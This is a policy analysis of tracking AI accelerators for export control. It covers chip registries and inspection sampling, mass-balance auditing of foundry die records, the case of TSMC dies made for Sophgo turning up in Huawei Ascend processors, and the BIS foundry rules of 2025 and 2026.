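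*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229.

Two rounds a year would take about 460 inspections. If the registry grew to ten million chips and BIS still wanted to detect the loss of 10,000, only one entry in a thousand would be false, so BIS would need about ten times as many inspections.

CNAS suggests that owners mail the chosen chips to one of about 30 American commercial offices around the world, with too little notice to bring them back from China first. Staff would check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. If an owner could not produce a chip, BIS could investigate its earlier holders or temporarily block the owner's purchases.

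This method only works if honest owners keep their entries up to date. If careless reporting made one entry in a hundred wrong, inspectors would find as many missing chips as they would after a large smuggling operation, and somebody would have to follow up each case. A more basic limitation is that inspectors pick chips from the registry, so if 10,000 accelerators never entered it, none of them could be picked, however many inspections BIS paid for.

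### Registration by the designer or by the foundry

Convergence argues that only two or three American vendors would need to comply with a manufacturing registry, since Nvidia and AMD together had over 95 per cent of the market in 2024. This argument is strong for an agency with little money. The vendors also have information that a foundry may lack. Nvidia knows which dies will become accelerators, whether the finished product exceeds the performance limits in the export rules, and who bought it. TSMC makes thousands of products for other companies and has less reason to know what each is for.

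However, the 95 per cent is a share of the chips that companies sell. Convergence notes that most other designers keep their chips and sell access to them through the cloud. Google's TPUs, which Shavit lists alongside Nvidia's GPUs as hardware for large training runs, can train a model without being sold. An export-control agency might tolerate this gap, because a chip that stays in Google's own data centre has not reached a smuggler, but a count of all accelerators would have to include such chips.

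Designers outside American jurisdiction are harder to cover because BIS can't simply order a company like Huawei to register its processors. A company could also hire a foundry to make accelerators while describing them as something else. Under Convergence's plan, only that company would have to report the chips, and it would have a reason to hide them. The Chinese designer Sophgo's order with TSMC, which came to light later in 2024, showed that this was a practical concern.

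Even an honest designer can register only the chips it knows about. If Nvidia ordered 1,000 wafers and the foundry secretly ran 1,010, Nvidia's records would still balance. They would also balance if an employee at a test company marked working dies as failures and took them home, because Nvidia would have no independent evidence that the dies had worked.

Registration by the foundry closes these gaps, but it is politically difficult. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, so Washington would have to persuade Taiwan or rely on the foreign direct product rule. Convergence predicts that American allies will object if the United States demands reports on transfers between foreign companies. A demand for a foundry's production records would probably meet at least as much resistance. The foundry also can't report who owns a chip three years after making it.

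It would be better for the foundry and the designer to report separately. The foundry would list every die it made for a designer, the designer would list every accelerator it accepted, and the packaging company's records would connect the two lists. A thief would then need accomplices in more than one company, or access to more than one set of records. Comparing the lists is much less useful where the designer and the manufacturer are the same company, as with most of Intel's chips, because one management could adjust both.

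### Counting what the factory made

Shavit thought it might be relatively straightforward to determine how many advanced chips the world produces by monitoring the production lines. This seems right for wafers, but dies are harder to count because many of them fail and an auditor has to know what happened to the failures.

The large die in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which would be enough for 86 such dies if they could cover it completely. But rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

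π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*),

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *A* the area of the die. This gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 sites per wafer. A plant that finishes 100,000 wafers therefore makes about 6.3 million dies, good and bad.

For mass balance, the record has to account for every die site. Suppose 70 per cent of the dies work (an invented figure) and somebody enters one per cent of all sites as scrap even though their dies are good.

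| | Honest record | False record |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on 100,000 wafers | 6,300,000 | 6,300,000 |
| Entered as working | 4,410,000 | 4,347,000 |
| Entered as scrap | 1,890,000 | 1,953,000 |
| Yield according to the record | 70 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Rejected dies in the scrap store | 1,890,000 | 1,890,000 |

Both records add up to 6.3 million, but 63,000 working dies are missing from the false one. An H100 contains one large die, so the missing dies would be enough for six clusters of 10,000 accelerators.

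An auditor who sees only the average yield would have to notice the difference between 70 and 69 per cent, and could not do so from a single wafer. One per cent of 63 sites is less than one die, while the number of working dies would vary by three or four from wafer to wafer even if defects occurred at random. Real defects often cluster, which makes the variation larger.

More data would not solve the problem, because nobody outside the plant knows the true yield. Yields differ between products and plants, and they change as engineers adjust the process. Over 100,000 wafers the random variation nearly cancels out, so an auditor who knew that the true yield was exactly 70 per cent would spot a missing percentage point immediately. Without that knowledge, the auditor cannot tell whether a yield of 69 per cent is the result of theft or of a slightly worse month.

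The two cases differ in the last row of the table. If the plant must enter every site separately and keep its rejects until an audit, an inspector can choose entries marked as scrap and ask to see the dies. In the false record, 63,000 of the 1,953,000 supposed rejects are missing, or about 3.2 per cent. An inspector who made 71 random requests would have a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing die, by the formula that CNAS used for smuggled chips. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, because a die of this size weighs about a gram and a half at full wafer thickness, and the whole year's rejects would weigh about three tonnes.

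The inspector also has to check that the right die is in the box. Some rejects fail before the tester writes an ECID, and others may be too damaged to return one. The plant could keep these in trays that preserve their positions on the wafer, so that the inspector can compare the pattern of empty places with the test map. A thief might fill the gaps with broken dies from other wafers, but retesting a few rejects or examining them under a microscope would make that risky. Dies that only partly work need their own category, because a designer may sell them in a weaker product.

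All this assumes that the auditor knows how many wafers the plant processed. If the plant ran a thousand wafers in secret, or falsely reported them as broken, it would have another 44,100 working dies at a 70 per cent yield. Sastry and colleagues think a foundry is unlikely to underreport its output in practice, but they say monitors could detect it by installing instruments on the manufacturing equipment or by looking for undeclared purchases of the materials that chipmaking consumes. Blank wafers are an obvious material to check, since the number a plant bought should equal the number it processed, broke or still has.

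Purchases further down the supply chain offer another check. If the 63,000 stolen dies were the kind used in Nvidia's GB300 generation, they would make 31,500 GPUs. Those GPUs would need 252,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make, and capacity on an advanced packaging line. A thief could store bare dies for a while, but turning them into accelerators would involve more companies and create more purchase records.

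### Accelerators that already exist

A registry that opened tomorrow would have no record of the large stock of chips already sold. In 2023 Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. CNAS estimated that about one million export-controlled accelerators were abroad that same year. The stock has grown a great deal since. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 licences alone could let Chinese companies buy just under a million more.

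The government could require owners to declare the chips they hold by a certain date, and compare their declarations with the foundries' old records. The comparison would be rough, because without destruction records an auditor could not tell whether missing chips were in landfill or in a secret data centre. Suppose foundry records show five million single-die accelerators and owners declare 4.5 million. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, two years of breakdowns would remove 487,500 chips, almost the whole difference.

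The undeclared stock limits what a registry can prove. If 100,000 accelerators may be outside it, an inspector cannot rule out a training run that uses all of them. Shavit accepts this limit but expects old chips to matter less as new ones improve. CNAS estimated that the performance a buyer gets per dollar doubles about every two years, which supports his expectation. Breakdowns will shrink the undeclared stock only slowly. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, more than three quarters of today's chips would still work after five years.

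Someone caught with an unregistered accelerator might claim to have bought it before the registry opened. The lot number in the ECID can refute this if the foundry still has a record of when it made the lot. Foundries should therefore preserve their existing production records now, even if agreement on a registry is years away.

### Trade secrets

A foundry has good reason to resist the audit that mass balance requires. Its yield on a new process affects what each chip costs and shows a competitor how well the process works. The number of wafers a designer orders reveals how many accelerators the designer expects to sell. Companies at the NIST workshop were already reluctant to share proprietary data, and a list of every rejected die would be particularly sensitive.

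Some of this information can stay in the plant. The foundry could send the registry only the numbers of working dies and let an inspector examine the rejects on site, with a published hash of the full record to guard against later changes. The inspector could also choose from all sites without seeing the full list of rejects, and the foundry would produce either a registry entry or a rejected die for each site chosen. If one per cent of sites were false, the inspector would have to check 230 for a 90 per cent chance of detection, compared with 71 from the reject list. But an inspector could use those 230 sites to estimate the yield only to within about six percentage points either way, which would be of little use to a competitor.

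Order volumes are harder to hide, since the registry exists to count chips. Companies do disclose such figures when they want something in return, as exporters of H200s do when they certify their Chinese and American sales to BIS. The larger danger is having all the figures in one place. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with reports on companies' use of computing power would be an attractive target for spies, and a registry with the location of every large cluster would surely be one too. Storing production and ownership records separately would at least limit what a single theft could reveal.

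### Privacy and small buyers

Sastry and colleagues also ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a registry, and whether it could leave out small consumers. Data-centre accelerators are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so most owners are companies. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer, and Shavit would exempt individual buyers. Both exemptions would apply only while such purchases remain a small part of the market.

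A smuggler could exploit an exemption for small purchases by splitting up a large one, for example by collecting 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 purchases of eight. American businesses must report cash receipts of more than $10,000, and related payments count together, so a customer cannot avoid the report by paying in instalments. A chip registry could likewise count linked buyers' purchases together and require anyone who accumulates more than eight accelerators to register them. The registry should keep the factory entry even for exempt chips. It need not name an exempt buyer, but the seller could keep the name on the invoice in case the chip later turned up in a large cluster.

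### The regulator's capacity and the cost

According to CNAS, BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all kinds of controlled products. A registry of ten million accelerators would require some 5,000 inspections a year for AI chips alone. Convergence calls BIS severely underfunded. It thinks a president could order the agency to create a registry, but that normally only Congress could provide more money. It did not expect Congress to pass a registry law soon.

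CNAS estimated that the full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Most of this would pay for 33 staff, three in a central office and one in each of 30 offices abroad. Each inspection would add only $200. These sums are modest by the industry's standards, since either would buy fewer than 300 accelerators at the $40,000 each that CNAS assumed. CNAS asked for about $57 million more a year for the agency as a whole, of which about $45 million would modernise its enforcement.

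The estimate assumes that owners can post their chips to inspectors, which was practical when a technician could pull an accelerator out of a server. In a GB300 rack the GPUs are soldered to boards, so an owner would have to send a much larger and more valuable part. Inspectors would need to travel more often, or BIS would have to challenge the keys inside the chips remotely and save visits for doubtful cases. Tang and Tran's working group sees a similar role for location verification, because a rough signal of where a chip is can help officials decide which owners to examine first.

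CNAS counted the government's costs and assumed that exporters would supply the registry's data. Mass balance would add work for foundries and test companies, which would have to record every site, store rejected dies and receive inspectors. Much of this would extend records TSMC already keeps to find defects. The harder question is whether TSMC would open those records to a foreign government, since BIS has no inspectors in its plants.

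## The Sophgo order: TSMC dies in Huawei processors

TSMC made a large number of AI dies for the Chinese company Sophgo, and in 2024 the dies were found in accelerators from Huawei, which TSMC was not allowed to supply. The case gives some idea of how much regulators could learn from a foundry's records if they had full access to them.

### How the dies reached Huawei

Huawei was an ordinary TSMC customer until 2020. Its first large accelerator, the Ascend 910 of 2019, had a compute die for the AI calculations, a smaller die for input and output, and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, TSMC made the compute die in a 7 nm process until September 2020. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to send it American goods or technology. In 2020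 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei. TSMC told the Taipei Times (2024) that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

A successor, the Ascend 910B, nevertheless appeared in servers as early as 2022, and the Chinese internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of the chips in 2023. Some reports named SMIC as the manufacturer.

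Sophgo is a Chinese designer of AI chips for tasks such as video analysis. Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* links it to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines whose head reportedly co-founded Sophgo. The exact date of Sophgo's order is not public, but Tom's Hardware places the production in 2023 and 2024. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis put the order's value at about $500 million.

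In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, opened a 910B and traced its compute die to TSMC's 7 nm process. It told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the American and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have gone to a restricted company. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the die matched the one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nm or better that could run AI. Reuters' *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* reports that the department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. The department also issued stricter rules for foundries that month.

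Sophgo denies any business relationship with Huawei. Shilov reports in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* that Sophgo sent TSMC the results of an internal investigation meant to clear it. Huawei said that TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rule took effect, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". The match between the dies is strong evidence against Huawei's account, and an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei. It is less clear how they got there, because the published evidence doesn't establish who took delivery from TSMC or what Sophgo's managers knew.

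TSMC dies kept appearing in Huawei processors after the shipments stopped. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the newer Ascend 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with South Korean memory. These findings contradict an earlier claim by Tom's Hardware that SMIC made the compute dies for both the 910B and the 910C, and that TSMC had supplied only the older 910 die.

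### How many dies, and how many accelerators

Neither TSMC nor Sophgo has published the size of the order. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites unnamed government officials who put it at more than two million dies and say that Huawei has all of them. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put it at nearly three million in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report. Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis say 2.9 million. These figures are compatible, since the officials gave only a minimum. The agreement between Heim and SemiAnalysis is less reassuring because it is unclear whether they counted independently.

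An order of this size would not have stood out at TSMC. CSIS gives the die an area of 666 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. If every die worked, 2.9 million would take about 36,000 wafers. At the 41.5 per cent yield that CSIS reports for Nvidia's first GPUs in TSMC's 7 nm process, they would take about 87,000. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million wafers of this size in 2024, so even 87,000 wafers is less than 0.7 per cent of one year's shipments.

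The number of accelerators depends on the model, because a 910B contains one compute die and a 910C contains two. It also depends on how many survive packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of 910Cs did.

| Dies from TSMC | If all went into 910Bs, before losses | If all went into 910Cs, before losses | 910Cs left at 75 per cent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 750,000 |
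| 2.9 million | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | about 1.09 million |

SemiAnalysis assumes 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. These would use exactly 2.9 million dies, which allows for no packaging losses, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit.

Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A lack of memory would therefore not have stopped Huawei from using all of TSMC's dies.

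SemiAnalysis estimates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, and forecasts 805,000 for 2025, counting dies from both TSMC and SMIC. It says output would have been much lower without the TSMC stock, which it expected to run out by about the middle of 2026. According to CSIS, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60 per cent of the performance of an Nvidia H100 when running finished models, but was unattractive for training new ones. At that ratio, even the lower estimate in the table would match 450,000 H100s for running models.

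### The billion-dollar penalty

American export law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. In April 2025, Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A fine of $1 billion would be the maximum for an order of $500 million. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had taken no public action. The department normally begins with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond.

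Other accounts soon reported the possible fine as fact. SemiAnalysis wrote eight days later that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, described the fine as being assessed. There is no public sign that BIS ever imposed it. In February 2026 BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252.5 million, which Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* called one of the agency's largest penalties. That description does not rule out a larger penalty, but a $1 billion fine would have been an obvious comparison.

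As of October 2026 the case therefore appears to be unresolved, with no penalty and no public decision to drop it. The delay is not unusual. Applied Materials made its last illegal shipment in July 2022 and settled three and a half years later. A similar interval after TSMC's halt in October 2024 would end in spring 2028.

Past cases also suggest that any penalty could be well below the maximum. The table includes the sensor maker Bosch, whose settlement Evertiq reports in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026).

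| Company and year of penalty | Goods and recipient | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27 per cent |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking equipment to SMIC | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 200 per cent |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sensors and software to Huawei | About $72 million | $36 million | 50 per cent |

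For an order of $500 million, these shares would mean fines of about $136 million, $1 billion and $250 million. Bosch had reported itself, which usually reduces a penalty. TSMC also went to the authorities, but only after TechInsights had told it about the die, so BIS may not give it the same credit.

Even the full $1 billion fine would equal only about ten days of TSMC's 2024 net income. CSIS argues that the consequences of supplying Huawei should be colossal compared with the revenue. A fine of twice the order's value hardly meets that standard, although losing access to American equipment would.

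### What a serial record would have added

If every die in the order had carried an ECID, and TSMC had recorded when it made and delivered each one, TechInsights could have read the number from a working 910B before opening it. TSMC could then have looked up the number the same day.

When the news broke, it was unclear whether Huawei had ordered the 910B before the 2020 restrictions, so the die could have been explained as old stock. A lot number showing production in 2023 would have ruled that out. The record would also have tied that die to a delivery for Sophgo, a connection investigators had to infer from the design, and Sophgo would have had to explain where the lot had gone. The total in TSMC's record would have settled most of the argument over whether there were two or three million dies.

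The ECID circuit is part of the chip's design, so a designer who plans to divert the chips has a strong incentive to leave it out. To prevent this, TSMC would have had to refuse to make large dies that lacked the circuit.

Nobody could have detected the problem from the same record before the teardown. The dies were genuine, TSMC had made them on the dates stated, and Sophgo had ordered them. A mass balance check would have passed because no die was missing from the factory's records. TSMC would have had an accurate record of what each die was and where it came from, but not of whom it was made for. A foundry can establish a die's identity and origin with its own test equipment, but it relies largely on the customer to say whom the die is for.

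A registry's record of the dies would have ended when they left TSMC under Sophgo's name. To track them further, the registry would have needed reports from Sophgo and from whoever packaged them. An inspector with the power to check Sophgo's stock would have needed very few visits to discover the problem, because nearly every die listed there would have been missing. But the stock was supposed to be in China, where an American inspector could not simply turn up, and Sophgo could have named another buyer for the missing dies.

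TSMC says in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips. This is a fair defence for what happened after delivery, but a less convincing one for what TSMC could see beforehand, because a foundry needs a chip's complete layout to make it.

### Checks that might have exposed the order

TSMC was unusually well placed to compare designs because it had manufactured the original Ascend 910. Shilov, citing Reuters, reports that the chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the 910. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies* calls the dies Huawei's own design. TSMC could have searched each new layout for large blocks that matched restricted companies' old products, and might have found the resemblance before making any wafers.

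Huawei could evade such a search by rearranging the blocks, and moving a design to a different process changes the layout anyway. The search would also raise false alarms, because unrelated companies buy the same ready-made circuits. Customers might object to TSMC using one company's confidential design to screen another's.

A simpler check would have been to ask what the chip was for. Heim argues that the design was evidently for AI, and that TSMC should therefore not have made it for any company headquartered in China, because the chips might be diverted to Huawei. This check would have worked even if nobody at TSMC had recognised the Ascend. It was probably the best opportunity to stop the order, because it required only the layout and the customer's address.

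Investigating Sophgo's ownership looks less promising. CSIS describes Huawei's intermediaries as shell companies, but Sophgo had products of its own, and its known connections were to Bitmain. Bitmain depended on TSMC's advanced processes, so it had a lot to lose by helping Huawei, which would have made Sophgo look safer. Finding out who was paying for the wafers and which of Sophgo's products needed millions of large dies would have been more useful.

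Ownership checks also have to be repeated for every new customer. CSIS warns that even an approved chip designer might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf. In their later article, Patel and colleagues say they believe Huawei still uses shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC. If so, a registry limited to AI accelerators would not list those chips, even though buying them from TSMC frees up capacity at SMIC to make more Ascends.

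The packaging company could have confirmed what became of the dies. According to Heise, TechInsights found that the 910B's packaging resembled TSMC's CoWoS process but suspected it was a Chinese copy. TSMC therefore probably handed over bare dies and never saw the finished product. TSMC could have insisted on a packager that reported how many dies it received, what it mounted them with and who collected the packages. An honest packager would have seen that it was assembling Huawei's accelerators.

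A packager working for Huawei could have lied, so TSMC would have needed one with no reason to protect Huawei, such as ASE or Amkor. The confirmation would also have come only after TSMC had made some of the dies. But TSMC could have limited that number to about 2,000, which is how many dies of this size one lot of 25 wafers holds, by holding back the next lots until the packager had accounted for the first.

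## US rules for foreign foundries, 2025 and 2026

US law gives BIS a good deal of power over what foreign foundries ship. Since January 2025, foundries have had to treat nearly every advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip unless they have a specific reason not to. BIS tightened the rule in November 2026, and within days TSMC and Samsung reportedly stopped some deliveries to Chinese customers, including chips for phones.

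### How American law reaches a plant in Taiwan

Export controls usually apply to goods that leave the country imposing them, but the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made entirely abroad. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that a product with no American parts can come under the rule if it is the "direct product" of American software or technology, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a direct product. Using a machine designed in the United States is enough to bring a product under the rule, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

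Suppose TSMC makes an accelerator die in Tainan for a Chinese company and sends it to Malaysia for packaging. Although the die never enters the United States, BIS can treat it as a product of American technology if TSMC etched it with a machine from Lam Research, a Californian company. TSMC needs a licence only if the chip also falls into a controlled category and the rules restrict either its destination or the company behind the order. The relevant category is 3A090.a, which covers powerful chips for data centres.

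Leading foundries cannot easily avoid the rule. Liu's *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (2025) reports that TSMC and Samsung rely heavily on equipment from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and that American companies also dominate chip design software. A chip remains under US control even after it is built into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

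A foundry that breaks the rules could be fined, or it could lose its American suppliers if BIS put it on the Entity List. Losing them would hurt the foundry long before it needed a new machine, because chipmaking requires constant maintenance, adjustments and updates. But shutting down TSMC would also deprive Nvidia and Apple of their chips, so smaller measures, such as fines or delayed licences, are a more believable threat.

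### The presumption of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published its foundry rule on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from the end of that month. Before then, foundries mainly had a list of warning signs, such as a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors.

BIS had identified several ways around this. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were still powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order dies just below the limit and have another company package them into a more powerful chip. The foundry might not notice, because its contract could forbid it to analyse the customer's design file and performance is hard to judge from the file. This weakens the argument that TSMC should have recognised the Sophgo design from its layout, although TSMC could presumably insist on different contracts.

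BIS therefore based the new rule on two facts that are easier to check, namely the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. A foundry or OSAT must presume that a logic chip (one that calculates, as opposed to a memory chip) falls under 3A090.a if the foundry made it at 16/14 nm or below. The same applies to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

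- The designer is "approved" or "authorised", two kinds of status that BIS defines in the rule.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product is below the transistor limit.
- An OSAT approved by BIS packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For products without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028.

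The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At the density of Nvidia's H100, about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up about 305 square millimetres. A 200-square-millimetre die would have 19.7 billion transistors and pass, but a package with two of them would have 39.3 billion and fail.

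The Sophgo dies would have failed too. They were made in an older process, but even at half the H100's density, 666 square millimetres would hold almost 33 billion transistors. A packaging company could not have truthfully signed the attestation, so TSMC would have needed a licence.

### Approved and authorised companies

The US government has already vetted the approved designers. The original list has 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Tesla, Google's parent Alphabet, and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, but none from South Korea. The 24 approved chip packaging and testing companies (OSATs) include ASE, Amkor, TSMC and Samsung.

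Approval lets the foundry accept the designer's own statement of how powerful a chip is, but it does not exempt the chip from export controls. An Nvidia accelerator is still a 3A090.a product, and sending it to China still requires a licence.

A company can apply for approval if it has designed chips or has credible plans to do so. BIS looks at its customers, its record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion, and may want to visit. Companies based in China or Macau, or with a parent company there, cannot apply because BIS thinks they might be pressured to give the foundry false information.

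Authorised status is temporarily available to designers in Taiwan and in countries that the United States trusts on export controls, such as Japan and South Korea. The designer must not have a Chinese parent, and it must give the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Every such designer originally qualified until 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days from its application for approval. A South Korean start-up that applied on the last day would have until 29 June 2027 to get approved.

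BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. That is few compared with TSMC's 534 customers in 2025, though many of those customers use older processes or order through companies that already have approval.

### What foundries report

The foundry has to file a quarterly report on the controlled chips it makes for authorised designers. The report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and for each type of chip the product name, the model number if known and the quantity sold. The foundry also attaches a questionnaire about the customer, which includes whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the foundry can't explain a suspicious answer, it has to investigate before shipping the chips.

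The November 2026 rule added a monthly report for some exports to Southeast Asia and Brazil. Serial numbers and ECIDs do not appear in BIS's account of the quarterly report or in National Law Review's list of what the monthly report must contain.

| | Quarterly report, from 2025 | Monthly report, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who files it | Foundries | Companies shipping to American-owned users in five countries |
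| Which chips | Controlled chips for authorised designers | Specified advanced computing products |
| What it says about the chips | Designer, product, model and quantity | Product, stock number, performance and quantity |
| What it says about the buyer | The designer's details and the questionnaire | Buyer, parent company, destination and further users |
| Number for each chip | None listed | None listed |

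The monthly report gives a stock number (SKU), which is the same for every unit of a product. Suppose a foundry reports 40,000 accelerators for a Taiwanese designer, and police later find one of the same type in Shenzhen. The report would confirm that the designer had bought accelerators of this type, but not whether the one in Shenzhen was among the 40,000 or when the foundry made it.

Adding the serial numbers to the reports would be technically easy. With a 45-bit ECID, as in lot N4K72C, a list of 40,000 dies would take up 225 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Foundries already send the reports to a BIS address and are accountable to BIS for what they report.

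The bigger gap is that foundries do not have to file quarterly reports on chips for approved designers. Nvidia and AMD, which dominate accelerator sales, are both on the approved list. Even if BIS required the existing reports to include every ECID, they would leave out the great majority of accelerators. The exemption makes sense for an agency looking for another case like Sophgo, since Nvidia is unlikely to be ordering chips on Huawei's behalf. A registry, however, would need to include the largest designers first.

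### The changes of November 2026

BIS released its next major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. It took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most of it concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes such renting as one of three routes to advanced computing that BIS wanted to close, along with smuggling and orders for Chinese-designed chips at foreign foundries.

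For foundries, the main change is that many designers can no longer rely on a transistor count attested by the foundry or an approved OSAT. This applies to designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any country in BIS's existing groups for national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. China is in the arms-embargo group. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status, or else the foundry needs a licence.

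| Designer | How its small phone chip could avoid a licence before | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as MediaTek | Through the designer's status | No change |
| Taiwanese start-up without a Chinese parent | Through authorised status, or an attestation | No change until its authorised status ends; attestation still possible |
| Singaporean start-up | Through an attestation | Must win approval, or the foundry needs a licence |
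| Chinese company | Through an attestation | The foundry needs a licence |

Location and ownership count separately. A design office in Tokyo with a Chinese parent fails because of the parent, while an independent company in Kuala Lumpur fails because of its address. National Law Review therefore advises foundries and OSATs to recheck all their design customers on both points.

BIS also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 rule had relied for its worldwide reach on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week and said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The presumption remained, but the worldwide requirement behind it apparently had little force. The new requirement depends on the designer, so it applies wherever the foundry sends the chip. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (1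 December 2026) points out that Israeli companies cannot become authorised and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

Foundries also have to consider who they are making a chip for, even if it never goes to China. BIS says an older restriction on hardware "for an entity" based in China has always covered cases where a Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser. It advises companies that read the restriction more narrowly to report themselves. A foundry that acted on this would have to review its past orders as well as its current ones.

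BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change the details. The rule applies in the meantime.

### TSMC and Samsung stop some deliveries

On 19 November, the day the rule came into force, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would suspend some deliveries while they applied for licences. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays the report, which cites several people briefed on the matter. TSMC did not respond to the newspaper and Samsung declined to comment, according to World Journal's *美祭新出口管制 台積特定晶片暫停銷陸 三星同步喊卡*.

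The suspensions reportedly include phone chips. TSMC makes processors for the Chinese phone companies Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip business. It is unclear from the report whether Samsung has stopped deliveries to either. An industry source expected BIS to approve the phone chips eventually but warned of serious production delays.

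Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) explains why the rule affects phones. Previously, a Chinese designer could have an independent packaging company confirm that its chip was below the limits, and TSMC or Samsung could then deliver it without a licence. The January 2025 rule based this on transistor counts, although some reports call it an exemption for non-AI chips. A phone processor passed because it was small and had no high-bandwidth memory, and nobody had to prove that it would be used in a phone.

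Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also paused shipments for some non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* quotes Nikkei's source as saying that the rule covers chips for phones, self-driving systems and other products, and that it would hit start-ups in many Asian countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that Tom's Hardware did not say how many shipments were paused or for how long. The evidence therefore suggests that the rule can apply to car chips, but no car maker is confirmed to have gone without them.

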